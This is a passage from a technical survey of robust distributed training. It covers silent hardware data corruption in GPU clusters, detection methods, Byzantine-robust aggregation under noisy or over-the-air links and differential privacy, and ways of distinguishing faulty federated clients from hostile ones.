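| 9 | 0.0011% | 9.6 × 10¹² | 1.7% |
| 13 | 0.00000001% | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| 2 | none | | 0.2% |

Wrong values were rare on most machines and came in bursts. Some were enormous, but the gradients stayed close to correct. On machine 9, values were off by a factor of almost 10¹³, yet the gradient was never off by more than 1.7%. One likely reason is that a relative error can be huge when the correct value is almost zero. The two measurements also come from separate runs, and the constant comparisons between submodules slowed the machines down, which made errors less frequent.

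Over a whole training period, the parameters on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy ones. Drift alone does not make a model worse, and the loss curves stayed nearly identical. Machine 13 made no error for 450 steps and then drifted too. Most machines drifted at a similar speed, although some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error only triggers the drift, and that the shape of the loss then drives the two models apart.

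They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one of them, CosmosQA, the model trained on the healthy machine answered 90.8% correctly, and most of the models from the faulty machines came within a percentage point of that. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on machine 6 the loss jumped shortly before the end of training, and the finished model scored 0%. The same machine caused no such collapse on other question sets. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used faulty hardware, found that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training is.

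In these experiments the faulty machine did all the computation, with no healthy workers to dilute its errors. The pre-training runs were also short, so they could have missed damage that takes longer to appear.

### Errors that fade and errors that last

Researchers can't choose where a real defect occurs, so other groups inject errors deliberately. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in the bfloat16 inputs of matrix multiplications on a single GPU. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Flips in the five highest exponent bits raised the loss or turned it into "not a number", while flips in the sign or fraction bits had no noticeable effect.

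The damage also depended on which kernel, or small GPU program, the error occurred in. The smallest model used five matrix-multiplication kernels in the forward pass, which computes predictions, and ten in the backward pass, which computes gradients. Errors in the backward kernels caused almost all measurable increases in the final loss and could raise the length of the gradient from about 2 to 10¹⁹ or infinity.

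Language-model training usually clips the gradient after averaging, instead of clipping each worker's update. If one worker's error makes the average infinitely long, clipping multiplies it by $\tau/\infty = 0$, and the step loses every machine's work. Without clipping, the damage can be permanent, because the usual optimiser divides each step by a running measure of past gradient sizes. One infinite value makes that measure infinite, so the affected parameters stop changing, and in one test without clipping, training stalled completely.

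Frequent errors did much more harm than rare ones. The loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38 with errors in every step, 4.77 with errors in one step out of ten, 4.33 with errors in one out of a hundred, and 4.30 with errors in one out of a thousand, the same as without errors.

Tyagi and colleagues studied defects that stay in the hardware. They simulated stuck circuits in the design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, recorded the resulting error patterns, and replayed them in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. One of the 16 GPUs was faulty in each run. Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal. For the smaller model, the outcomes in percent were:

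| Number format | Within 1% of normal | Finished, but changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72.3 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 66.8 | 6.3 | 26.9 |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6 | 0.5 | 41.9 |

The paper calls FP8 the most resilient format because its surviving runs differed least, although its runs crashed most often. An operator may well prefer crashes, since they are easier to notice than a slightly worse model. In FP16, when the defect caused an error at every opportunity, half of the runs ended with a perplexity of about 28.6 or less, almost the normal 28.5, but the worst 5% ended above 192. Defects that caused errors in 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity. But some of the larger models that finished with near-normal perplexity did worse on tests of language understanding.

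Averaging helped against errors in the gradients for the model's weights because it divided them by 16. It helped less against errors in the forward pass or in the gradients that pass from layer to layer, probably because these spread through the faulty GPU's later calculations before averaging. At the same error rate, these errors crashed up to about 60% of runs.

The finding that forward errors can be serious differs from Altenbernd and colleagues' result. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation, that the harm depends on which component the error affects. In attention, the model compares each word's query vector with the key vectors of other words. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and these weights determine how much of each word's value vector enters the result.

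Xia's group corrupted one component per run, altering 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps. Errors in the value vectors and feed-forward layers made the loss jump, but later clean steps mostly repaired the damage. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. The attention weights still added up to one, so later results had a normal size, but the model was drawing on the wrong words and adjusting its parameters accordingly. These runs ended after about 2,000 steps, and longer training might have repaired some of the remaining damage.

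In the backward pass, the size of the gradients mattered more than the component. A gradient of about one millionth, or 2⁻²⁰, has the bfloat16 exponent code 01101011. Flipping the fourth digit from 0 to 1 multiplies the gradient by 65,536. Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divide the gradients by it afterwards. The scaled gradient has the code 01111010, so the same flip divides it by 65,536, which does little harm. Scaling does not protect the first digit, which is still 0 for any scaled gradient smaller than 2.

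### Why data centres keep the plain average

A robust rule would stop a gradient of 10¹⁹. A mild one such as the trimmed mean would reduce accuracy only slightly, because data centres can shuffle their data evenly across workers. The main obstacle is that the individual gradients never arrive together in one place. Each machine adds its numbers to a partial sum and passes the sum on, and some newer network switches do the adding. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a single gradient takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Machines could share the work of a coordinate-wise median by each collecting one slice of every gradient, but this would require replacing software and hardware built for addition.

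A "worker" is also rarely a single chip. Large models do not fit on one GPU, so operators split each layer over several GPUs and give different layers to different groups. Suppose 128 GPUs hold one copy of the model. A cluster of 10,000 then has 78 copies, each producing one gradient. An error on one GPU spreads to others holding the same copy before they finish computing the gradient. A robust rule would have to discard the work of all 128 GPUs to exclude the error, and it would not identify the defective one.

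Data centre operators hold the data and control the machines, so they can also repeat a calculation and compare the results, which a server training on people's phones cannot do. This works only if healthy machines agree exactly. Normally they do not, because they may add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. ByteDance fixes the order of operations during all its production training. Zheng and colleagues measured a change of less than 0.01% in the time per step, and debugging time fell by 70%.

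### Checking the calculation

The cheapest checks use the mathematics of the calculation. If a GPU multiplies two matrices $A$ and $B$, the sums of the rows of the result must satisfy

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The right-hand side takes far less work than the full product. But rounding also makes the two sides differ, and in 16-bit formats it can hide a real error. Ma and colleagues could not detect corruption reliably this way. Lei's group computes the sums inside the chip at 32-bit precision, before it rounds the result to 16 bits, and can detect errors about 10,000 times smaller as a result.

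The AEGIS system also checks calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs discard many intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again in the backward pass. AEGIS stores a short fingerprint of the original result and compares it with a fingerprint of the recomputed one. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance, and the checksums and related warnings found the other six. When a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats the calculation while the GPU is waiting for data.

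SDCHunter, a system by Zheng and colleagues, starts after something has visibly gone wrong. It splits the cluster into two halves and replays fewer than 100 steps on both with the same data. It then compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass between groups of layers to find the copy of the model that contains the defect. Training restarts without that copy within an hour, and engineers identify the exact GPU offline. Comparing the output of every kernel on every GPU would be more precise, but it added 684% to the running time.

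Altenbernd and colleagues watch for sudden jumps in the size of the parameter changes and repeat the step when they see one. In their tests, each undetected fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. Detecting faults and repeating the affected steps brought the final loss back to its fault-free value at all three model sizes. Xia's method computes the queries and keys twice in every layer and monitors the other components for unusual magnitudes.

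| Method | Added running time | Errors or defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's diagnostic tests | hours, with training stopped | 2 of 8 faulty machines |
| Lei and colleagues | 0.86% in production, up to 2.6% with every check on | 8 of 8 faulty machines |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1.1% to 3.9% | 40 of 40 faulty GPUs, 91% of injected errors |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | about 1% | depends on the chosen sensitivity |
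| Xia and colleagues | 1.65% to 6.76% | all but the query and key check: 15% to 35% of small errors, 67% to 85% of large ones |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the 40 GPUs seem to be the ones that SDCHunter itself had found, and Lei's eight machines had also shown corruption before the test. Neither figure measures how many defects went unnoticed. Other checks at ByteDance found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed, in a part of the model it did not cover. The 91% for injected errors is probably the better guide.

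Xia's full method had a modest detection rate for small errors, but it kept the final loss of a one-billion-parameter model within 0.001 of normal, even with heavy corruption that otherwise made training diverge. When errors were small, much of this benefit came from scaling the gradients. However, Xia's tests, like those of Altenbernd and colleagues, switched the errors off whenever a step was repeated, whereas a real GPU can make the same error again. Zheng's defective GPUs made errors in anything from 100% of replays to one in a hundred million. Repeating a calculation on the same chip works well for rare errors, but constant ones require a comparison with another chip.

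After finding an error, the operator goes back to a saved state from before it occurred. Late detection means more training has to be repeated, because the training program may have saved corrupted states in the meantime. The operator also has to remove the defective GPU, because every hardware fault that Lei's group detected eventually recurred on the same device. One GPU passed every test after a restart and failed again a month later. As ByteDance removed faulty GPUs, the number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the observation period to five in the second.

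### The worst case without an attacker

These findings support the worst-case model on the size of errors, since a defective chip can return infinity. The statistical model of link noise does not fit these errors, because they come in bursts and depend on the data. Links caused none of the incidents at ByteDance, probably because error checks protect them.

But protection against colluding workers is of little use here. Robust rules would also miss much of the damage that Ma and colleagues measured. If one of 78 copies of the model sends a gradient that is 5% wrong, the average is off by less than 0.1%, and the faulty gradient probably lies well within the normal variation between workers. A robust rule would then accept it, and the defective chip would stay in service. A fingerprint can expose the same error even if only one bit differs.

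Checking the calculation is therefore usually the better defence for an operator who controls the machines, and it typically takes 1% to 4% of running time. Limiting the length of each copy's gradient would still be a sensible backup for errors that the checks miss. In federated learning, a hospital can run the same checks on its own computers, but whoever runs the server has to trust the hospital's report of the result.

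## Noisy links and hostile workers at the same time

Unlike a data centre, a network of cheap radio sensors may be unable to correct transmission errors or check its own calculations, and some of its sensors may be hostile. The remedies for noise and for attackers then conflict. Averaging many updates reduces noise but lets attackers influence the result, while selecting a few updates can exclude the attackers but leaves more noise.

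Suppose 100 workers should all send the same value, but each link adds noise with variance 0.09 and 33 hostile workers send a value that is wrong by 1. The expected squared error of an average is the noise variance divided by the number of updates averaged, plus the square of the hostile workers' share of those updates.

| Updates in the average | Hostile among them | Error from noise | Error from attackers | Total |
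|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 67 | 0 | 0.0013 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 67 | 7 | 0.0013 | 0.0109 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 33 | 0.0009 | 0.1089 | 0.110 |

A single honest update is hardly better than the average of all updates. Averaging all 67 honest updates is by far the best choice, but the server has to identify them first, and noise makes that harder.

### Noise as cover for an attack

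Small, steady errors can get past robust rules and add up from round to round. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. All the hostile workers shift their updates together, staying within the normal spread of honest updates. With a fifth of the workers hostile, the attack reduced a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 50%. The attackers did not need to see the honest updates, because all workers had similar data and they could estimate the spread from their own.

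In those experiments, the spread came from random batches of data, and link noise widens it. If honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the links add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the received updates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.09} \approx 0.32$. An attacker can then hide an error about three times as large as it could without link noise.

Noise weakens the guarantee of an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule in the same way. The rule's error bound grows with the variance of the honest updates, and noise of variance σ² on each of $d$ parameters adds $d$σ² to that variance. With 90,000 parameters and σ = 0.01, it adds 9. The noise vector then has a length of about 3, which stays the same when the honest updates shrink late in training.

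Worker momentum averages out the noise from random batches but not link noise, because the worker computes its running average before the link adds its error. The server would have to average what it receives from each worker over several rounds, which works only if the same workers keep participating.

### Basil: keeping the best model in a ring

The conflict is worse in networks without a server, where noise can accumulate as models pass from one worker to the next. Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr (2021), in *Basil*, proposed a defence for such networks against software and hardware faults as well as attacks. The workers, or nodes, form a ring and train one after another. When a node's turn comes, it does the following:

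1. It tests the latest models from its $S$ predecessors on a small batch of its own data.
2. It keeps the model with the lowest loss.
3. It takes one gradient step from that model and sends the result to the next $S$ nodes.

If $b$ nodes may be Byzantine, $S = b+1$ guarantees that every node receives at least one honest model. A smaller $S$ usually works too, since honest nodes lose contact only if $S$ Byzantine nodes are consecutive. For 100 nodes in random order, 33 of them Byzantine, the probability of such a run is at most 0.05% for $S=10$ and about 4 × 10⁻⁷ for $S=15$.

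A node's own data are a poor test if other nodes have different data. Elkordy and colleagues therefore let each node share a small part of its non-sensitive data anonymously before training. In their experiments, sharing 5% was enough to keep Basil robust on uneven data.

A node can easily detect a model full of random numbers by testing its loss. But if the node keeps only one model, it also keeps all of that model's noise, as in the first row of the table.

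### How noise builds up around the ring

Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *FedSharp*, estimated how much noise remains. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature $h$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. It therefore multiplies the variance $v$ of the accumulated noise by about $1-2\eta h$. Each hop also adds fresh noise, with variance σ²/$q$ if the node averages $q$ received models. The two effects balance when

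$$v = (1-2\eta h)\,v + \frac{\sigma^2}{q} \quad\longrightarrow\quad v^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{2q\eta h}$$

In their experiment, σ was 0.01, $h$ was set to 1, and the learning rate fell from about 0.03 to 0.001875 over 500 rounds. At the end, a node that keeps one model has a noise floor of

$$v^* = \frac{0.01^2}{2 \times 1 \times 0.001875 \times 1} \approx 0.027$$

and a node that averages 33 models has a floor of about 0.0008. The standard deviations are 0.16 and 0.03 per parameter, compared with 0.01 on a single link.

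Lowering the learning rate during training raises the noise floor about sixteenfold here, though it normally helps a model settle. Smaller steps correct less of the noise from each hop, so by the last round a model retains the noise of roughly its last 267 hops, compared with 17 at the start.

### How FedSharp works

FedSharp averages $b$ models instead of keeping one. With $b=33$, each node does the following when its turn comes:

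1. It takes the latest models from its 66 predecessors. At most 33 of these nodes are hostile, so at least 33 of the models are honest wherever the attackers stand in the ring.
2. It computes the coordinate-wise median of the 66 models and discards any model that differs from the median mainly in a few parameters.
3. It tests the remaining models on a batch of its own data and ranks them by loss.
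4. It averages the 33 models with the lowest loss, which divides the variance of the fresh noise by about 33.
5. It takes five gradient steps from this average and sends the result to the next 66 nodes.

The screening in step 2 addresses a weakness of ranking by loss. In the "hidden" attack, hostile nodes send the average of the honest models with one parameter changed by a large amount. Averaging removes most of the noise, so the hostile model can have a lower loss than any honest one and rank first.

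To find such models, the node calculates each model's deviation from the median and divides the largest entry of that deviation by the root mean square of all its entries. The network for handwritten digits had about 90,000 parameters. Noise spread over all of them gives a ratio of about 4.8, while a change to a single parameter can give a ratio of up to 300. The node discards models with a ratio above 11.9.

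The local training in step 5 adds two terms to the loss. The first is the squared length of the gradient, multiplied by the estimated noise floor. It steers the model towards parameters where the loss changes slowly, so the remaining noise does less harm. The second pulls the model back towards the average from step 4, which keeps a node with unusual data from moving it too far.

### Results with 33 hostile nodes

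Sinha and colleagues simulated 100 nodes, 33 of them hostile. The attackers either sent random models (the Gaussian attack) or used the hidden attack after behaving honestly for 20 rounds. For each attack, the researchers tested both even and uneven divisions of the data. Across the four combinations, FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy on MNIST, and Basil reached 29.4% to 38.1%. On CIFAR-10, FedSharp reached 32.8% to 48.8% and Basil 10.0% to 30.5%.

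Noise caused most of Basil's decline under the Gaussian attack. Basil rejected every hostile model in that attack, and its accuracy fell in much the same way in a control run with noisy links and no hostile nodes. On CIFAR-10, it ended at the level of guessing even without attackers.

Under the hidden attack, Basil often selected the hostile models. It still did better on CIFAR-10 than under the Gaussian attack, because the hostile models contained less noise than the honest ones. On MNIST, FedSharp's screening kept the hidden attackers' share of the average to about 2%, and its accuracy was higher than even Basil achieved under the same attack with noise-free links.

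The comparison favours FedSharp in two ways besides its design. FedSharp's nodes each received 66 models, while Basil's received ten, and FedSharp's nodes took five gradient steps per turn instead of one. According to the formula for the noise floor, the five steps alone should lower the floor about fivefold. Running Basil with five steps would show how much of the gain comes from averaging and screening. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data and the hidden attack, FedSharp led Basil with data sharing by only 33.0% to 31.6%, and Sinha and colleagues consider this lead too small to be conclusive after a single run.

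The noise was also simpler than on real links. It was independent and Gaussian, with the same strength everywhere, and every node knew that strength and used it in training. Both datasets contain small images, and the networks were small too.

Neither attack resembled the one by Baruch and colleagues, which spreads a small shift over many parameters. Such a shift has no peak, so it would probably pass FedSharp's screening, and only the ranking by loss could then stop it.

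FedSharp is meant for analogue transmission, where some error remains after the receiver processes the signal. On a digital link, error correction mostly removes the conflict. Error correction takes air time and energy, but so does sending every model to 66 nodes.

### When the radio channel adds the updates

Over-the-air aggregation, in which the workers' signals add up on the way to the server, saves the most air time. But the server never receives the individual updates that it would need for a median, a trimmed mean or Krum. Azimi-Abarghouyi, Fischione and Huang (2025), in *Over-the-Air Federated Learning*, write the received signal in essentially this form:

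$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k\,p_k\,u_k + z$$

where $u_k$ is the update of worker $k$, $c_k$ is the gain of its link, $p_k$ is the amplification it chooses, and $z$ is the receiver's noise. If every worker chooses $p_k$ to cancel differences between the links, $y$ is proportional to the sum of the updates.

An attack can be impossible to detect from the sum alone. In the earlier example, four honest workers and an attacker who sends −9.2 produce a sum of −5, the same as five honest workers who each send −1. *Communication with Adversarial Users* gives the general principle that no receiver can reliably distinguish between two explanations that lead to the same distribution of received signals.

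Losing the individual updates also helps privacy. *Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air* (2025) describes analogue over-the-air computation as a form of secure aggregation.

An attacker can gain further influence by transmitting with too much power. Honest workers with strong links reduce their power so that their signals match the weakest one when they reach the server. In the simulations in *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), workers were 150 to 500 metres from the server, and amplitude fell with distance to the power of 1.1. Ignoring fading, an attacker at 150 metres could reach the server with about 3.8 times the amplitude available to a worker at 500 metres.

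Some robust methods need only sums. In one, each worker sends the sign of every parameter's change, and the server takes the sign of the total as a majority vote. Yao and colleagues object that this loses precision and does not withstand strong attacks. Another method approximates the geometric median through a series of weighted averages. The channel can compute these one at a time, but each round then needs several transmissions. Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues list computing the median and the trimmed mean over the air as open problems.

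### Recovering some protection with groups

A compromise is to divide the workers into groups that transmit in separate time slots. The signals within a group add up in the air, so the server receives one combined update per group and can compare them.

One hostile worker spoils its whole group, as in bucketing, so a median needs at least 13 groups to be safe against six attackers. This takes 13 time slots instead of one.

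Using more groups also increases the noise, because the receiver adds noise in each slot. For $n$ workers in $N$ equal groups with unchanged transmission power, the noise variance of the overall average rises from $\sigma^2/n^2$ with a single group to $N\sigma^2/n^2$. With one worker per group it is $\sigma^2/n$, the same as for separate transmissions.

FedSAC, the method of Yao and colleagues, needs fewer groups because it puts suspected attackers together:

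1. The server computes a reference gradient on a small clean dataset of its own. It discards any group whose combined update points in too different a direction.
2. Workers gain reputation when the server accepts their group and lose it when the server discards the group. Groups with attackers fail more often, so over many rounds the attackers' reputations fall behind.
3. The server gives the workers with the lowest reputations zero weight and places them in the same groups.
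4. It groups the other workers by the strength of their links, adjusted for their weights. This reduces noise, because a worker with a strong link no longer has to match a very weak one.

The simulation had 40 workers, six of them hostile. The table shows how many honest workers would be in groups without an attacker, calculated from these numbers.

| Groups | Workers per group | Honest workers in clean groups, random grouping | Honest workers in clean groups, attackers together |
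|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.4 on average | 20 |
| 5 | 8 | 9.4 on average | 32 |
| 10 | 4 | 20.3 on average | 32 |
| 40 | 1 | 34 | 34 |

When workers are split into two groups at random, both groups almost always contain an attacker. If the server knows which workers to suspect, it can keep attackers out of one group. The simulations are consistent with this calculation. For a fixed amount of air time, FedSAC was most accurate with two groups, while random grouping was most accurate with five.

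On CIFAR-10, FedSAC improved accuracy over random grouping by 5.9% to 7.1%, depending on the attack, and needed 54% to 67.5% fewer rounds to reach the same accuracy. It was also more robust to low transmission power. When Yao and colleagues grouped workers by link strength without adjusting their weights, most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 disappeared. Honest workers with links about as strong as the attackers' kept ending up in discarded groups, so the model learned less from their data.

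FedSAC needs a clean dataset that represents the task, and the server has to assume how many workers are attackers when it picks those with the lowest reputations. Each worker also reports the length of its gradient, which the server uses to set weights but cannot check against the worker's individual update.

### Noise added for privacy

Some systems add noise on purpose, because updates can reveal private training data. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the probabilities of what a worker sends. To achieve this, each worker limits its gradients to a length $B$ and adds normally distributed noise to every parameter. For training with all local data in every round, Boudou and colleagues use the standard deviation

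$$\sigma = \frac{2B\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{s\,\varepsilon}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $s$ is the number of examples per worker. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions to the limit.

With $B=1$, 500 rounds, 1,000 examples per worker, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, σ is about 0.21. For a model with 90,000 parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 64, while the gradient has a length of at most 1. Averaging over 100 workers reduces the noise to a length of 6.4. With 100,000 examples per worker, the averaged noise would have a length of 0.064.

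Privacy noise weakens robust rules in the same way as link noise, but it has to stay, unlike link noise, which engineers can remove. Longer training does not simply average it out, because each worker must add more noise per round when there are more rounds.

In their trilemma paper, Allouah and colleagues calculated what this costs when the server itself may try to infer private data. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee a training error below

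$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n s^2} + \frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 s^2} + \frac{f}{n}\,G^2$$

The first term is the error due to privacy alone, and the last is the error due to robustness alone. The middle term appears only when a system needs both. It is smaller than the first by a factor of $d/f$, so with 90,000 parameters and ten hostile workers it is 9,000 times smaller. In large models, the best possible rule therefore adds almost nothing to the error due to privacy.

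SMEA achieves this limit for strongly convex losses, but the medians may not. Their known error bounds multiply the middle term by another factor of $d$, so with $f$ hostile workers it is $f$ times as large as the first term, which is the error from privacy alone.

The difference comes from how noise enters the guarantees. For most rules, the bound contains the total variance, to which noise adds $d$σ², or 90,000σ² in this example. SMEA's bound contains only the variance along the direction where it is largest, to which noise adds roughly 1,000σ² with 90 honest workers. For larger numbers of workers, Boudou and colleagues suggest CAF, a faster variant of SMEA.

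*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) tested the trimmed mean in a simulated fraud and clinical-risk task with 20 clients, a quarter of them hostile. It measured performance by the F1 score for the rare class, which combines the share of rare cases the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. With privacy noise, the trimmed mean scored about four times as high as plain averaging, but its advantage narrowed as the noise increased. The paper recommends choosing the noise level and the number of trimmed values together.

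Earlier proofs for private and robust training often assume that gradients have a fixed maximum length, which is false even for a simple quadratic loss. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues removed this assumption in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026). Their method combines clipping, two kinds of momentum and a robust aggregation rule. They proved that it converges with high probability and tested it on small networks trained on handwritten digits.

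The conflict depends on where the noise enters. If workers trust the server with their updates, the server can apply the robust rule first and add noise only to protect the published model, so the noise does not mask attacks. Allouah and colleagues cite results in which privacy and robustness even support each other in this setting. Hospitals and banks may be unable to trust a server with their updates, and their workers then have to add the noise before the server can check them.

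## Can a server tell a broken worker from a hostile one?

A robust rule can exclude a bad update without identifying the cause, but the operator still has to decide what to do with the worker that sent it. A clinic whose scanner has a dirty lens can clean it, and is worth keeping because it may have the only images of a rare tumour. The operator should permanently remove a hostile worker. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, study computer-controlled machines and warn that confusing faults with attacks leads to the wrong remedy and possibly to severe disruption.

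The argument against making the distinction is that if the server gives workers with apparent sensor faults a second chance, attackers have a reason to send updates that look like sensor faults. Operators can avoid this by applying the same penalty whatever the cause. *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) describes a system in which each client locks a deposit before it trains and loses it if the update is missing or has the wrong format. A client whose phone battery dies therefore loses as much as one that deliberately withholds its update. A client that sends a poisoned update in the right format gets its deposit back, and Balla and Lalis say that the system is not a complete defence against poisoning.

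### Why a single update cannot settle it

Roy and Dey put the problem of imitation into a formula. Their simulated machine has two state variables. An attacker can tamper only with the control signal, which pushes the machine along the direction (3, 2), while faults push it along (2, 5). A diagnostic program estimates the unknown push $\eta$ and computes

$$M(\eta) = \text{distance from } \eta \text{ to the nearest possible attack} - \text{distance from } \eta \text{ to the nearest possible fault}$$

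A positive $M$ indicates a fault and a negative $M$ indicates an attack. For the push (2, 5), the distances are 3.05 and 0, so $M$ is 3.05. For the push (3, 2), they are 0 and 2.04, so $M$ is −2.04. If an attack has exactly the same effect as some fault, $M$ is zero and nobody can tell which it was.

A Byzantine worker can send any vector, so every update is a possible attack. The first distance is therefore always zero, and $M$ can never be positive. The server can identify an attacker from a single update if no fault could have produced it, but it can't prove from a single update that a worker is merely broken. Even to identify an attacker this way, the server needs a complete list of possible faults, and flipped bits can produce almost any number.

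### What imitation costs the attacker

Observing a worker for longer helps, because an attacker who convincingly imitates a broken worker is limited in what it can do. *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for vehicles with several sensors that measure the same quantity. A GPS receiver gives wrong positions in a tunnel and recovers afterwards, so the vehicle should keep using it. The paper describes each sensor by three numbers: an error bound $\varepsilon$, a window of $w$ readings, and the number $e$ of readings in any such window that may be off by more than $\varepsilon$. The manufacturer supplies these numbers, or engineers estimate them from test data.

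A sensor that exceeds its allowance counts as attacked or permanently faulty. An attacker can avoid detection by staying within the allowance, which requires most of the sensor's readings to be nearly correct. Park and colleagues also limit the harm such an attacker can do by combining readings over time into an interval that is certain to contain the true value.

The method separates short errors from lasting ones, which does not always separate accidents from attacks. A sensor with a permanent offset looks like an attacked one, and Park and colleagues would remove that sensor too unless software could correct the offset. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), on industrial control systems, says that most detectors of sensor attacks cannot tell an attack from a faulty reading. It also criticises a method of this kind for needing several sensors per quantity, which federated workers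 rarely have.

An allowance for bad rounds could still be useful in federated learning. Suppose the server clips long updates and tolerates five bad rounds in 100 from each worker. An attacker who stays within this limit can push the model at most a twentieth as far as one who attacks in every round. But the server can count only the bad rounds it detects, and it would probably miss the small coordinated shifts described in *A Little Is Enough*.

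Persistence is one of five signals that a server or operator might use:

| Signal | What would suggest an accident | Can an adaptive attacker fake it? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence over rounds | The error stops by itself or after a repair | Yes, by attacking only occasionally, which does less harm |
| Direction of the error | It is random, or matches a known defect | Yes, by adding noise or copying the defect |
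| Agreement among suspects | Only workers with the same equipment or software agree | Yes, by making the hostile updates differ |
| Behaviour on test inputs | The model is wrong on whole categories | Partly, by behaving normally on everything except chosen inputs |
| Device diagnostics | An independent test finds the defect | Yes, if the attacker controls the device that reports the result |

### Comparing neurons on random images

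Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *FedDebug*, use test inputs to find the client responsible when a shared model gets worse. The server has no test data of its own, so it uses random images and compares what happens inside the clients' models:

1. It generates random images and keeps up to ten on which at least five clients' models predict the same label, with a different group of clients agreeing each time.
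2. For each image, it records which neurons in each model are active, meaning that their output exceeds 0.003.
3. It leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models.
4. The suspect is the client whose omission leaves the most neurons in common.

Suppose neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active in two of the four models, 1, 2, 3 and 5 in the third, and 1, 6 and 7 in the last. The first three models share three active neurons, but any three that include the last model share only one, so the last client is the suspect.

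Gill and colleagues tested this with one mislabelled client among ten. The shared model's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 71.1% when 60% of that client's labels were wrong, and to 57% when nearly all were. FedDebug picked the right client on all test images when every label was wrong. When 40% were wrong, it did so on about 87.5% of the images for one type of network (ResNet) and 58% for another (DenseNet), compared with 10% for guessing. The fault was harder to find when it did little harm. Choosing the client picked most often over several images would probably improve on the 58%.

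The success rate averaged 90.3% with two to seven mislabelled clients among 30 or 50, but it was only 50% to 80% with ResNet and 50 clients. The search takes about 2% as long as a round of training.

FedDebug identifies which client behaves differently but not why. Gill and colleagues list labelling mistakes, measurement errors, communication problems and poisoning as possible causes, and the procedure would give the same answer for all of them. It also always flags a client, even if none is faulty, so a developer first has to notice that something is wrong. In the tests with uneven data, clients had different amounts of data but randomly distributed classes, so the results do not show whether FedDebug would flag an honest clinic with unusual patients. By default, the system bans the flagged client and retrains the model without it from the round where the fault began, although the developer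 can readmit it.

An attacker can't prepare for particular test images, because the server generates them after the upload. But random images will hardly ever trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) starts from such an input after the model has misclassified it. For an input $x$ with the wrong label $y$, the server gives client $i$ the score

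$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^\top u_i^t$$

where $u_i^t$ is the client's update in round $t$, $\alpha_t$ is a weight for that round, and the sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part. The score is positive if the client's updates made the model more likely to give $x$ the label $y$. The server computes the same score for another input with the same label. A client that simply has many examples of category $y$ should score high on both, while an attacker who targeted $x$ should score high mainly on $x$. This comes closer to evidence of intent than anything in FedDebug, but it needs a known victim, and an attacker who merely wants to make the model worse has no particular target.

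### Comparing the direction of updates

*ASMR* (Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) tests one method on both hostile and unreliable workers. The method uses the angles between the models that workers send. Two models that point the same way have a cosine distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1. The server calculates each worker's average distance to all the others, then compares these averages to give each worker an outlier score. If three workers are 0.1 apart and a fourth is 0.9 from each of them, the three have a score of 0.80 and the fourth has 2.45. The server sorts the scores, finds the largest gap and excludes every worker above it. Unlike MultiKrum, the method doesn't require the number of bad workers in advance.

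In the experiments, ten workers trained a classifier on images of colorectal tissue. The hostile workers added noise to their models or reversed the sign of their updates. The unreliable ones trained on images with blood cells or grease spots over the tissue. In one set of tests, four workers were bad, each in a random 75% of rounds, and MultiKrum left out three workers in every round. The figures are percentages.

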